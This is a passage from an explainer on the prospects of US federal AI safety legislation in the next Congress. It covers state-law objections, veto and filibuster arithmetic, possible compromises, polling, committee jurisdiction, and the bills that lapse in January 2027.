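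Some groups oppose particular state duties. The Center for American Entrepreneurship's *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation* (2026) objects to Illinois's audits because nobody yet has the infrastructure to conduct them credibly. This lack of infrastructure is also a problem for the FRONTIER Act. The free-market R Street Institute includes the RAISE Act in a list of the ten worst kinds of state AI policy.

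Supporters of open-weight models also objected to SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a downloaded model if its maker might have to shut it down. Wiener had already limited that duty to copies under the developer's control, but the worry persisted. A federal shutdown law would probably face the same objection. The AI Kill Switch Act exempts non-commercial providers, but such an exemption would not help a company that publishes some models and sells others.

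### Counting the votes

From January 2027, Democrats will hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. They can pass a bill in the House without Republican votes, but in the Senate they need 60 votes to end a filibuster. If Trump vetoed the bill and every member voted, an override would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans to join them.

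Democrats could abolish the filibuster with a simple majority, but that would help only with bills Trump was willing to sign. They may therefore gain more by finding out what he would accept.

Trump has "bristled at anything that could hinder the industry", the Associated Press reports, but that isn't a threat to veto a particular bill. In March the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". One possible deal would use that standard to limit state laws, as Trump wants, and give Democrats mandatory federal audits or tests. Trahan's revised bill sets a federal floor instead, which gives up the limit on state laws that Trump and much of the industry want most. Obernolte, her Republican co-author, had not agreed to the revision by 1 December. It may gain Democratic votes in the House, but the party needs them least there.

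A narrower compromise might be easier to reach. Congress could set a single national deadline and form for incident reports, where differences between states add cost but little safety, and let states require stronger audits. Fiefia and other state lawmakers might still object to any federal limit on what they can require. On the panel with Schruers, Fiefia accepted a federal role in catastrophic risks that cross state lines but opposed a three-year freeze because "Three years is a lifetime in AI".

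Sponsors could also attach AI rules to a bill that Trump would find hard to veto. Lawmakers are trying to add chip export limits to this year's defense bill, with support from Speaker Mike Johnson and Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. But Trump vetoed the annual defense bill in December 2020, partly because it left legal protections for social media companies in place. Congress overrode him nine days later, but large majorities of both parties had voted for that bill, and no AI safety bill has yet attracted such support.

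Public opinion could help win those votes. In an AP-NORC poll in September 2026, 64% of Americans said AI had been developing "too fast". In a November exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. But the exit poll combined AI with data centers. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers, so some of the 56% were probably thinking about electricity bills or land rather than AI risks such as engineered viruses.

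A 2025 Gallup survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a technology policy group, covered a trade-off closer to the one before Congress. Of those surveyed, 80% wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and 9% preferred the fastest development even if it meant fewer rules. Support for rules is broad, but supporters can still disagree about licenses, private auditors and state laws.

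Some advocates are hopeful despite the vote count. Nat Purser of AVERI, which supports audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that she sees "real dealmaking potential in the next Congress", partly because state laws put pressure on federal lawmakers to act. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology suggested that Democrats align their proposals with the White House's March framework, whose requests include protecting children, limiting electricity costs and preventing censorship. None of these requires testing whether a model can help make a weapon, so Democrats would probably have to combine frontier safety with some of Trump's priorities in one bill.

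### Which committee would write the law?

The agency that a bill puts in charge often determines which committee takes the lead. In the Senate, Cantwell's framework and a bill like the FRONTIER Act would most naturally go to the Commerce Committee, because both rely on the Commerce Department. The Homeland Security Committee would have a strong case for handling a shutdown law run by the Department of Homeland Security. The Energy Committee oversees the Energy Department, which would run Hawley and Blumenthal's testing program. The Judiciary Committee held the first licensing hearings and usually handles bills that let victims sue. Mark Warner, who may lead the Intelligence Committee, has his own AI framework.

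Sponsors can improve their chances by choosing an agency whose oversight committee supports the bill, but the committee most eager to regulate AI may not oversee the agency best equipped to test it.

The House has the same problem, even after Obernolte and Trahan split up their June draft. The FRONTIER Act still went to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee. According to Saxena, Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing on the act and a December vote on a bill that combined the pieces. Trahan's decision to rewrite the safety bill makes that schedule look very unlikely.

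A new committee could consolidate Congress's work on AI. Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select panel on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the idea to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Schumer has not said whether he supports a joint committee.

A select committee would need the power to send bills to the floor. Otherwise it could only investigate and recommend. The House gave a temporary committee that power in 2002, when Congress created the Department of Homeland Security. The standing committees sent it their recommendations, which it combined into one bill, and the president signed the law about five months after the bill was introduced. But members were responding to the attacks of September 2001 and the president wanted the new department, whereas an AI committee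 would start without that kind of agreement.

More than two dozen House members have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, led by Whitesides, Beyer and the Republican Nathaniel Moran. A caucus can help draft bills and find votes for them, but it can't formally vote to send them to the floor.

### What ends in January

This Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027, and every bill it has not enacted ends with it. Those include:

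- Hawley and Blumenthal's Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938)
- Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925)
- Lieu and Moran's AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917)
- Sanders and Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538)
- Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act

The MONITOR Act will also have to start again unless it passes within a month of Schiff's announcement. Cantwell's and Jayapal's frameworks, the SAFE AI Act draft and Anthropic's draft have no progress in Congress to lose, but a member would still have to introduce each of them as a bill.

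A bill's sponsors can easily reintroduce the same text on the first day of the new Congress, though it gets a new number and other members must sign on again. Regaining committee approval is harder. The 11 AI bills that the House Science Committee approved in July would need its approval again, and its members may have different priorities under a Democratic chair.

Some new members already have proposals. Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan wants to ban superintelligence and AI systems that design more capable successors. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, won a House seat in California and favors independently verified safety standards, fines for breaking them, and whistleblower protections. If the FRONTIER Act returns with its original override, Wiener will be able to vote on whether to displace SB 53.
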